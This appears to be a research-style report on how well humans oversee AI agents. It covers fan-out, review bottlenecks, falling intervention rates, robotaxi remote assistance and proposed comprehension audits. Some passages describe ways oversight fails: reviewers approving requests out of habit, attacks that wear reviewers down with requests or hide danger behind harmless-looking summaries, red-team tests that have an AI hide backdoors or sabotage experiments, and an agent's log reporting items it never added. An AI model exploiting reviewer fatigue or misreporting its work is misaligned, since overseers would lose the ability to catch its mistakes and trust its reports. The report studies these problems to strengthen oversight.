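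Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to check AI gives false confidence when the two systems share blind spots. If an agent's reviewer misses 20% of its mistakes, a second reviewer with the same miss rate would reduce that to 4% if the two fail independently, but would add nothing if they always miss the same mistakes. GDPval's automated grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time, close to the 71% at which the experts agreed with each other. But agreement on which output is better doesn't show that the grader would notice a rare, dangerous mistake. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human grading, partly because models often favour their own output.

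The chaining model gives the best reason to doubt the argument that verification will become scarce, although Demirer and colleagues don't discuss it. Verification becomes scarce only if the need for it grows faster than people's capacity to provide it, and more reliable agents need fewer checks. If each check takes four minutes, cutting the AI's failure rate from 10% to 1% per step lengthens the best chain from nine or ten steps to about 100. That cuts human time per step by about 90%, so people could oversee roughly ten times as much work without checking faster. A lower error rate also makes some checks not worth doing, and a firm can drop those to save effort without being reckless.

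This objection depends on how checking time grows with the amount of work checked. In the chaining model, checking the end of a hundred-step chain takes no longer than checking its last step. If checking time instead grows in proportion to the number of steps, a chain is never better than separate checks, because the person has just as much to check and more attempts fail. GDPval's average of 109 minutes of review for 404 minutes of work doesn't show whether longer tasks took proportionally longer to review.

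Whether a human check is worth its cost probably depends on the kind of work. Where a program can test the result, the time a person spends on each check may barely grow. But someone still has to write the tests, which took 10 to 20 hours per program for Reboot's translations. The firm can spread those hours over many runs if it keeps changing the same program, but for a single translation they all go toward one job.

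## How many agents one person can supervise

Fan-out is limited because each agent takes up some of the person's time. The term comes from research on robots, where Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, estimate it from two quantities:

*fan-out = (time a robot can work alone ÷ time each interaction takes) + 1*

The same formula applies to AI agents. Suppose an agent works alone for 20 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of a person's time. While it works, the person can help four other agents, so the fan-out is 5.

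A robot's time alone ends when its performance falls below the level the user accepts, which may happen well before the robot stops. So a coding agent that has spent ten minutes on the wrong approach has already used up its time alone, even if nobody has noticed. Time alone also depends on the user, because people who trust a robot less step in sooner.

Interaction time includes choosing which robot to help, understanding its situation, deciding what it should do and expressing that in a form the robot accepts. Olsen and Goodrich think that understanding the situation is probably the biggest limit on fan-out, however capable the robots are, and that it takes more effort as the number of robots grows. Fan-out estimates based on interaction times measured with one or two robots will therefore be too high.

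At the invented firm, the agent works for 40 minutes on each task and staff spend 26 minutes on it, including the brief and the review, so the fan-out is about 2.5. If the agent took 80 minutes instead, fan-out would rise to 4.1, but each person would still finish at most 2.3 tasks an hour (60 ÷ 26). Fan-out is the number of agents needed to keep one person busy, but the human minutes per task determine how much work gets done.

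Fan-out also depends on which human work counts as interaction. If only the time Reboot's user spent answering escalations counts, the fan-out was roughly 120. Adding the hours spent preparing the hidden tests for all six programs reduces it to between 3 and 6.

### Waiting lines and lost context

The formula gives an upper limit because it assumes that each agent needs help only when the person is free. In practice, two agents may need help at once, so one has to wait. The table applies a standard model of waiting lines to the first example. Each agent still works alone for 20 minutes and needs 5 minutes of help on average, but both times now vary at random.

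| Agents | Share of time the person is busy | Average wait for help | Agents working, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 55% | 2 minutes | 2.2 |
| 5 | 80% | 6 minutes | 3.2 |
| 8 | 97% | 16 minutes | 3.9 |

The person could keep at most four agents working on average, however many there were, because each 5 minutes of help lets an agent work for 20 minutes. Going from five agents to eight adds an average of only 0.7 working agents and leaves the person almost no break. If agents need quick answers, the person has to be idle some of the time.

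Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added waiting to the formula:

*fan-out = time alone ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1*

If the agents in the first example wait 5 minutes on average, their fan-out falls from 5 to 3. Waiting time includes time in the queue and time when a vehicle needs help but the operator hasn't noticed.

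To measure these delays, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people each supervise four simulated drones on a mission against air defences. Each person did two half-hour sessions, one with seven events that required a change of plan and one with 13. Three people used each of the four versions of the software. The simplest version showed the schedule as a text table, and the most automated armed and fired the drones' weapons itself unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

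Failing to notice a problem caused an average delay of 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for queues. It accounted for 63% of all waiting in the easier session and 72% in the harder one, even when the time operators spent solving problems counted as waiting. In the harder session, including the delays cut predicted capacity by 36% for the most automated version of the software and by up to 67% for the others.

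One of the middle versions highlighted busy periods in advance and suggested changes to the schedule. Its users became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they lost track of the drones, and long queues formed. Only three people used each version, so this could be due to the particular people who used it. None of the participants had operated real drones, and Cummings and Mitchell warn against generalising from their results.

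An AI agent can send a notification when it has a question, but not about a mistake it hasn't noticed. The largest delay in the drone study therefore probably also applies to mistakes that agents don't report.

Cummings and Mitchell couldn't separate the time operators needed to regain context after switching between drones, so they counted it as interaction time. In the first example, two extra minutes per interaction would reduce fan-out from 5 to 3.9, before counting any waiting time.

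### Passing up only the hard problems

Economists have studied a similar limit in firms. In Garicano's *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000), workers solve the problems they know how to solve and pass the rest up to an expert. This saves the firm from teaching everyone how to handle rare problems. The expert spends time on every problem that comes up, including those the expert can't solve. The number of workers one expert can serve is

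*workers per expert = 1 ÷ (h × (1 − q))*

where *q* is the share of problems that workers solve themselves, and *h* is the expert's time per question divided by the time a worker spends on a problem. Suppose a problem takes a worker an hour and a question takes the expert six minutes, so *h* is 0.1. If workers solve 80% of their problems, one expert can serve 50 of them. If they solve 90%, the expert can serve 100.

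The fan-out formula gives nearly the same result. A worker who asks about one problem in five works alone for an average of five hours between six-minute answers, so the fan-out is 51.

In Garicano's model, a firm can have several layers, each passing up only the problems it can't solve. Reboot's delegate agent is such a middle layer. It settled 96 of the 125 escalations, so the user could handle escalations from about four times as many translating agents as without it.

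The model assumes that workers recognise the problems they can't solve. Agents often don't, so a person also has to review work that an agent considers finished. If the expert spends three minutes reviewing each result, in addition to answering questions, the number of workers per expert falls from 50 to about 14. Even if the agents never needed to ask anything, the number would rise only to 20, because the expert would still have to review each result.

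### How many agents people run

OpenAI reports that by mid-August 2026 its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, based on an eight-hour day. Before June, total agent time was below total human time. The ratio doesn't show how many agents a person supervises at once, because a single agent running day and night could almost supply the roughly 25 hours of agent work per human workday.

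OpenAI also says that more of its researchers now run four or more agents at once. The count is each person's daily peak and includes subagents that other agents started, which the researcher may never look at. Use varies widely among researchers. At OpenAI's public prices, the median researcher uses more than $600 worth of agents a day, and the researcher at the 90th percentile uses more than $7,000 worth.

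The heaviest users run far more agents than the average suggests. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that by June 2026, employees at the 99th percentile regularly generated more than 60 hours of agent turns a day. That is equivalent to more than 2.5 agents running around the clock, or more than 7.5 running throughout an eight-hour day. These figures don't measure how much attention each agent got, but more than half of OpenAI's successful tasks lasting 4 to 8 hours needed at least one intervention.

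### Review as the bottleneck

Anthropic reports that in the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. It says this increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain but has made human code review a new bottleneck. If reviewers read every line at their old speed, someone who used to spend five hours a week on review would now need 40.

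Anthropic has responded by having Claude review every proposed change before it is merged. Anthropic estimates that this would have caught about a third of the bugs that its engineers missed and that led to past incidents on claude.ai.

Anthropic doesn't publish figures on its review queue, but *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports detailed data from a mid-sized software company that set out in June 2025 to double its engineers' output with AI. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 *pull requests*, which are proposed changes to shared code that colleagues normally review. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month. The company's total grew 3.1 times, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times.

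| Share of pull requests with | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

He and colleagues report that the load per reviewer doubled. That figure seems to be all pull requests, including the growing share that no person reviewed, divided by all reviewers. If so, the number each reviewer looked at rose only about 1.6-fold. Most of that increase was in approvals without comment, which roughly doubled for the median reviewer, while reviews with comments stayed at about three a month. So the amount of careful reviewing per person hardly changed, and the company kept up by letting more pull requests skip human review.

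After adjusting for size, AI-written pull requests also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than other requests by the same author in the same month. This could be because they waited in a queue, or because AI-written changes are harder to judge.

The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, so many of the skipped reviews may have been unnecessary. But He and colleagues caution that counting reversals misses defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. The company had many new projects and no limits on AI spending, so its output probably grew more than a typical firm's would.

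*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* found a similar drop in review in open-source AI research code from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI use, and that rate held steady. For contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024, before agents were in use, to below 30%. Much of the gap between the two rates therefore predates agents.

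### Amdahl's law

Anthropic explains its bottleneck with *Amdahl's law*, a rule from computing about how much a process gains when only part of it speeds up:

*total speed-up = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ k)*

Here, *s* is the share of the original time that doesn't speed up, and *k* is how many times faster the rest becomes. Suppose a software change takes ten hours, including one hour of review by a colleague. If agents do the other nine hours of work ten times faster, the change takes 1.9 hours, a speed-up of 5.3. If they do it 100 times faster, it takes 1.09 hours, a speed-up of 9.2. However fast the agents get, the speed-up can't exceed 10 while the review takes an hour. Halving the review time would double that limit to 20.

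Staff at the hypothetical firm can finish at most 2.3 times as many tasks as they would by hand, and running thirty agents instead of three doesn't raise that limit.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. Those figures would fit Amdahl's law if coding made up about 36% of the work behind a release. This estimate is rough, because more coding activity may not mean faster coding, and some of the extra code may never have been meant for release.

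### Remote staff for driverless taxis

Driverless taxi fleets have far more machines per person. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that as of 17 February 2026, about 70 remote assistance staff were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Waymo was providing over 400,000 rides a week, which works out to less than two minutes of staff time per ride, including time spent waiting for requests.

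According to Waymo, these staff don't monitor the cars or drive them. When a car needs help deciding how to proceed, it sends a request for information, and a staff member gives advice that the car can accept or reject. This is close to Garicano's arrangement, in which the expert sees only the problems that workers refer to them. A separate team in the US handles more complex work, such as coordinating with emergency services. According to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), some US staff could also prompt a stopped car to move out of a traffic lane at 2 mph, but Waymo said this had happened only in training.

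The ratio of 43 cars per person is not a fan-out, because some of the cars are parked at any given time and staff need spare time to answer quickly. Calculating fan-out would require knowing how often cars ask for help and how long each answer takes. For *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven operators how often their staff step in, and all seven refused to say. The report also found that Tesla's remote staff can drive a car themselves at up to 10 mph. Someone who is driving one car can't help another, so even rare remote driving would lower fan-out considerably.

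A vehicle that gets no answer from a human may have to stop. Interiano (2026) told Markey in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that Aurora's driverless trucks would make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. By design, then, a long queue for human help should cause delays instead of accidents.

Remote workers can also give wrong answers. Markey's report cites a federal investigation that found a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker. Waymo says its cars can reject bad advice, but this car acted on it.

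Remote assistance is also only part of the human work behind the cars. Jalopnik's *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare* reports that each of Waymo's depots has about 70 workers who park, charge, clean and repair the cars. Waymo has about as many people on remote duty worldwide. In an ordinary taxi, the driver would do some of the depot workers' tasks.

*Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, October 2026) put the fleet at roughly 4,000 cars and cited a Semafor report that Waymo aims for 20,000 by the end of 2027. At the February ratio, that larger fleet would need about 470 remote staff on duty. If Waymo manages with far fewer, its cars may need less help or wait longer for it.

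## What a falling intervention rate does and does not show

A falling intervention rate can have several causes, just as fewer remote staff per Waymo car could mean better cars or longer waits. When interventions by Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 per session to 3.3, the agent had probably improved, but five other changes could also have caused the drop.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
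|---|---|
| The agent got better | The new version needs less help than the old one on the same mix of tasks, and people find no more defects later |
| The tasks got easier | The fall disappears when the firm compares tasks of similar length and difficulty |
| Users trust the agent more | The same people check less on low-risk work but as carefully as before on risky work |
| Users are tired | Reviews get shorter whatever the risk, and people miss more planted errors |
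| New users entered the data | The rate is flat among people who were there from the start |
| Checks moved elsewhere | Time records or code-review records show checking that the agent's log leaves out |

A firm can test the first explanation by giving a random tenth of its tasks to the old version of the agent. Suppose the intervention rate has fallen from 3.0 to 1.5, but the old version's rate on today's tasks is 2.0. Then two-thirds of the fall comes from changes in the tasks, the users or the way the firm counts, rather than from the new version.

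An influx of new users can lower the average intervention rate even if nobody changes their habits. According to Anthropic, the share of GitHub projects with active coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025, so many users are probably new. New Claude Code users interrupt about 5% of turns, compared with 9% for experienced users. If new users' share of all turns rose from 50% to 80%, the overall rate would fall from 7% to 5.8%.

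Trust and fatigue are the hardest to tell apart, because both lead people to approve more and read less. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) found both in interviews with 12 regular AI users. Some deliberately checked less when little was at stake or when the AI had done well before. Others said they might not notice they had stopped checking when they were busy. Manual approvals may also fall for reasons other than growing trust. Anthropic points out that Claude Code asks for approval by default, so some of the rise in auto-approval may come from users adjusting the product to their preferences as they get to know it.

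*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) suggests two signs of waning attention that a firm could look for in its logs. One is that reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same. The other is that reviews don't get longer as the agent's work gets more complex. Neither sign is conclusive, since people also read faster as they learn what matters.

Planted errors are a more direct test. The firm puts known mistakes into the agent's output and records how many the reviewers catch. It needs roughly 40 planted errors before a drop and 40 after to show reliably that a team's catch rate has fallen from 80% to 50%. It also has to remove any planted errors that reviewers miss.

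Waiting for real failures is a poor way to judge whether human oversight is adequate. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for the state in which agents do more than people can review, and warns that it can begin long before any failure gets through.

### Do people who approve agents' work catch errors?

Dissanayake and colleagues followed their interviews with an experiment in which 36 people each completed six Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, was wrong and failed the automatic checks in two, and contained a *silent defect* in the other two, meaning that it broke a requirement but passed the checks. Participants were told that the checks covered only basic functionality.

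Participants readily noticed the visible failures but fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases they left unfixed, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was almost the same whether or not they had fixed the defect, so asking reviewers how sure they are would reveal very little about whether a defect remains.

Time was a better guide to whether participants fixed the defect. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed it and 5.8 minutes on the others, though some of the extra time must have gone into the fix itself. How much they typed or moved the cursor made no difference. People who fixed the defect spent more of their time not typing (62%, compared with 43%), probably because they were reading or thinking, which a log of actions would miss.

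More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects (17% for beginners, 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced programmers), although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often delegated work to agents did no better than people who rarely did.

Feedback may help too. After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had actually performed, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Some of that increase could be due to practice. A visible failure also seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The 11 later defects involved only six people, so this is weak evidence. If the effect holds up, a more reliable agent would leave its users less alert, as Bainbridge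 predicted for operators of automated plants.

Participants in the experiment could have been either more or less careful than developers are in real work. Two-thirds of the agent's solutions were faulty, which should have made participants more suspicious than a developer whose agent is usually right. But they also had no stake in the code, which could have made them less careful.

The result suggests that a firm's intervention rate can fall while the work it accepts gets worse. Suppose an agent makes mistakes in 40 of 100 runs, half of them visible and half silent. People who correct every visible mistake and 39% of the silent ones make 28 corrections and accept 12 bad results. A new version still makes 40 mistakes, but all of them now pass the tests and are silent. Corrections fall by over 40%, to about 16, and accepted bad results rise to about 24.

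Better displays don't necessarily solve this. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies in which employees of a large technology firm, 12 per study, checked an agent that uses a web browser. In the first, participants ran several tasks at once. When the task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, person and agent together got it wrong in 10 of 12 attempts. In another case, the agent's log listed three items as added to a food order. The participant believed this, but the order contained only two.

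For the last study, the researchers built a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence for each. Participants judged whether finished answers were correct, each using both the standard display and the new one in a balanced order. They correctly judged 35 of 48 answers with the standard display and 37 of 48 with the new one.

The published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, but their confidence in those 11 cases rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale with the new one. The new display marked requirements with green ticks based on the agent's own reasoning, so an error in that reasoning could put a tick beside a requirement that had not been met. Participants also found errors faster, so a firm that measured only review time would have seen an improvement.

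These studies gave people time and asked them to look for mistakes. Approval prompts usually arrive while someone is doing something else, and in the earlier test with planted commands, most people approved a dangerous one. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents' handling of files and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't give the user enough information to decide. Approving a request to run a setup script, for example, looks routine but allows whatever code the script contains. These are reports of trouble, so they don't show how often prompts work.

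### California's disengagement reports

The longest-running public count of interventions comes from self-driving cars. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has required companies that test these cars on public roads to report each year how far the cars drove themselves and how often they *disengaged*. The state defines a disengagement as a case where the technology fails or where safety requires the test driver to take control immediately.

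The definition leaves out takeovers for convenience, such as a driver parking the car to get lunch, so each company must decide which takeovers were necessary for safety. To do that, it has to judge what the car would have done if the driver had left it alone, which is the replay question again.

Self-driving car companies counted disengagements differently. For 2018, Waymo reported roughly one per 11,000 miles and Apple roughly one per mile. Apple counted almost every takeover until the middle of that year. From then on it counted only those it considered important, and reported about one per 2,000 miles. Most of that improvement probably came from the new definition.

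A company can also lower its rate without improving its cars, by testing on wide, quiet roads or employing drivers who wait a little longer before they take over. A company that takes its cars into heavy traffic to find their weaknesses looks worse. Waymo and Cruise, which had reported some of the lowest rates, both said publicly in 2020 that the figures were a poor way to compare companies.

The reports cover testing, so they leave out the miles that Waymo's cars drive with paying passengers and nobody at the wheel, which are the best evidence of how the cars perform in service. Similarly, a coding agent's log leaves out review done in another tool.

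In April 2025 the DMV proposed replacing the disengagement reports with reports of specific events, including system failures, hard braking and cars that get stuck. Federal regulators have required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles since 2021. Events like these are harder to exclude by defining them narrowly than a driver's decision to take over, and a company can't reduce them by telling its drivers to wait longer before taking over. But crashes are rare, so a small fleet can drive for a long time before its crash record shows much about its safety.

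### Oversight needed and oversight achieved

A disengagement count can fall because a car needs less supervision or because it gets less. For AI research, the *oversight gap* described earlier separates these two cases, because it is the oversight needed minus the oversight achieved. Chan and colleagues also define *oversight capacity* as the expertise, staff time and tools available for oversight. Capacity doesn't guarantee oversight, because a company may leave it unused to save money or through neglect.

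They don't give oversight a unit. In the invented example below, it is the number of changes that a person needs to correct.

| | Before | Firm A, a year later | Firm B, a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes made by agents | 1,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Changes that need a correction | 100 | 40 | 200 |
| Changes that people correct | 80 | 40 | 80 |
| Interventions per 100 changes | 8 | 4 | 1.6 |
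| Oversight gap | 20 | 0 | 120 |

Firm B's intervention rate fell further, and its agents make fewer mistakes per change. Its people correct as much as they did before, but its gap is six times as large because the agents produce so much more.

The second row is the hard part because nobody has a list of the changes that needed a correction. Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for AI companies, three of which are most relevant to this problem.

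*Retrospectives on escaped defects* come closest to a direct measure. The company takes a random sample of its agents' work, such as code changes and analyses of experiments. For each item, it records what kind of human review the item received, which defects turned up, how serious they were and when someone found them. If defects become more common, the gap has probably widened. If they become more common under the same level of review, the agents' work needs more oversight than before.

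Chan and colleagues also expect this metric to take companies the most effort. Companies would have to agree on what counts as a defect and whether a quick glance counts as a review. The metric leaves out defects that nobody has found yet, so recent work looks better than it is.

In *red-teaming*, a company tells an AI system to sabotage an experiment or hide a backdoor in code, inside a copy of its research environment, and records how often its oversight catches the attempt. A high catch rate shows that the safeguards can work. It doesn't show whether people use them properly day to day, or how often an agent would try such things without being told to.

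*Permission lists* state which actions agents may take and what human approval each one needs. They are mostly relevant to how much oversight is needed, because an agent that can start a large training run without asking can do more damage. Chan and colleagues consider them one of the easiest places to start, but warn that the lists may not match practice, since companies may grant exceptions freely or people may approve requests without looking.

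A fall in interventions is more reassuring if defects found by sampling also fall, and much less reassuring if the permission list has grown. But a company could collect all of this data and still not know when to stop. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, by Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, raises this objection and proposes a different kind of limit.

### Comprehension audits

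A comprehension audit examines whether the people responsible for a piece of work understand it. A team can fail the audit even if its work is excellent. Bodkin and colleagues say that, of the figures AI companies publish, the intervention rate comes closest to measuring understanding. But an intervention counts the same whether a person has read the code and spotted a flaw or is telling the agent yet again that the program still doesn't work.

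The audit works as follows:

1. Independent auditors choose a contribution, such as a new training method or a completed experiment. They choose some at random and others because the records suggest that people have stopped paying attention.
2. The auditors study it without telling the team, then call a meeting at short notice so that the team can't cram.
3. At the meeting, which might last up to 90 minutes, the team explains the design, how the code behaves and why they made their choices. They can use AI to find things but not to answer questions.
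4. The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. At least one person has to be able to explain each important aspect, and nobody has to explain why a neural network behaves as it does.
5. After a failure, the company pauses any release that depends on the work until the team can show that it understands it. Repeated failures lead to rolling back earlier releases.

One of their fictional cases shows what this adds to ordinary measures. Agents have written about 70% of a program that runs experiments and promotes the best model. People reviewed every change, and all the tests passed. The team explains the overall design well but says that the program ignores experiments that stop early. The team fails because the program fills in the missing scores with the median of the other scores, so an unfinished experiment can win.

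Auditing a sample can be enough to detect a widespread problem. If a share *f* of contributions would fail, the chance that *n* random audits find at least one failure is

*chance of detection = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ*

If a quarter of contributions would fail, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If 5% would fail, 17 audits have a 58% chance, and it takes 90 audits to reach 99%.

Bodkin and colleagues also looked for signs of declining attention in the open-source code described earlier. People still reviewed about 80% of changes that showed no trace of AI. Judging by the review rate alone, little seems to have changed. But between early 2024 and June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code fell to 46% of the original rate for those changes and to 36% for changes with traces of AI. Over roughly the same period, the number of lines the median regular contributor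 submitted each quarter rose from about 6,300 to about 17,700.

Together, these figures suggest that reviewers are writing about as many comments as before on each contributor's work, or slightly more, but spreading them over nearly three times as much code. This inference is rough because the comment and output figures cover somewhat different groups of people. Fewer comments per line could also mean cleaner code, or more generated files that nobody needs to read. The traces of AI use are incomplete, so some of the changes labeled "no AI" surely had AI help. The researchers call the decline only suggestive of reduced attention.

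No AI company has tried a comprehension audit. Bodkin and colleagues propose a three-month pilot of at least 22 audits, which would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time, excluding the auditors' induction and the work of giving them access. The pilot would impose no limits on the company. They admit that finding no gaps could mean either that the staff understand their work or that the audits miss the gaps.

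### Should human involvement be mandatory?

Anthropic objects to requiring approval of every action, arguing that this would add friction without necessarily adding safety and that what matters is whether people can monitor an agent and step in. Resilient Cyber also quotes this objection.

The evidence on attention supports the first half of this. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) uses a thought experiment to compare two systems that ask for permission. One asks five times, and its user reads every request. The other asks hundreds of times, and by the three-hundredth request its user is clicking "approve" out of habit and lets the dangerous action through. Companies that sell agents report the same problem. Gomes and McPeak write in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, a post for the coding-tool company Cursor, that people stop reading carefully after enough prompts. The post introduces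 a feature that reduces the number of prompts, so Cursor has a reason to stress this problem.

An attacker could exploit reviewers who approve requests out of habit. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks that would wear reviewers down with requests or show them harmless-looking summaries. A law that required constant approvals could make such attacks easier.

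Bodkin and colleagues agree that approval without understanding is meaningless but draw the opposite conclusion, that companies should have to show understanding. They cite a 2024 statement by the International Dialogues on AI Safety that AI systems should not copy or improve themselves unless people explicitly approve it and help. They argue that a company complies only if its approvers understand what they are approving. Once companies have tried the audits, they want regulators to make them mandatory, with accredited outside auditors. Lin and colleagues (2026), whom they cite, also argue for a minimum level of human understanding, below which oversight is meaningless.

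Their argument also challenges the second half of Anthropic's case. A person who is free to interrupt an agent at any moment may still not notice that something has gone wrong. Participants in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues could inspect, test or change the code whenever they wanted, but they left 61% of the silent defects in place.

A defender of Anthropic's position could reply that the same experiment counts equally against mandatory checks, because every participant had to decide that the work was finished before moving on, which is in effect a mandatory review. In Anthropic's own tests, an AI reviewer also blocked far more of the planted commands than people refused. A rule that favors human reviewers over better ones could therefore lead to more disasters.

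Bodkin and colleagues answer that nobody has yet proved AI review adequate, so it can't replace human understanding. They also expect audits to make people more careful, citing a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and relied less on automation. To the objection that audits would slow companies down, they reply that only a sample of the work needs auditing. They accept that competing companies will be tempted to weaken the audits, which is one reason they prefer an outside mandate.

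The disagreement depends largely on whether understanding a system helps people catch its mistakes. The experiment gives some evidence that it does, since advanced programmers fixed more than three times the share of silent defects that beginners did. But the advanced programmers still missed 43%, and general skill isn't the same as knowing a particular system. A direct test would compare how many planted errors are caught by teams that pass a comprehension audit and teams that fail one.

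Regulators could also require results instead of a procedure. A rule might require a company's oversight, human or automated, to catch a certain share of planted errors of a given severity. The company could then drop approvals that don't help. This would meet Anthropic's objection to prescribed procedures, but it wouldn't satisfy those who think people should understand AI systems even if that doesn't catch more errors. California's experience suggests that someone outside the company would need to choose the errors, because a company that chose its own could make them easy to find.
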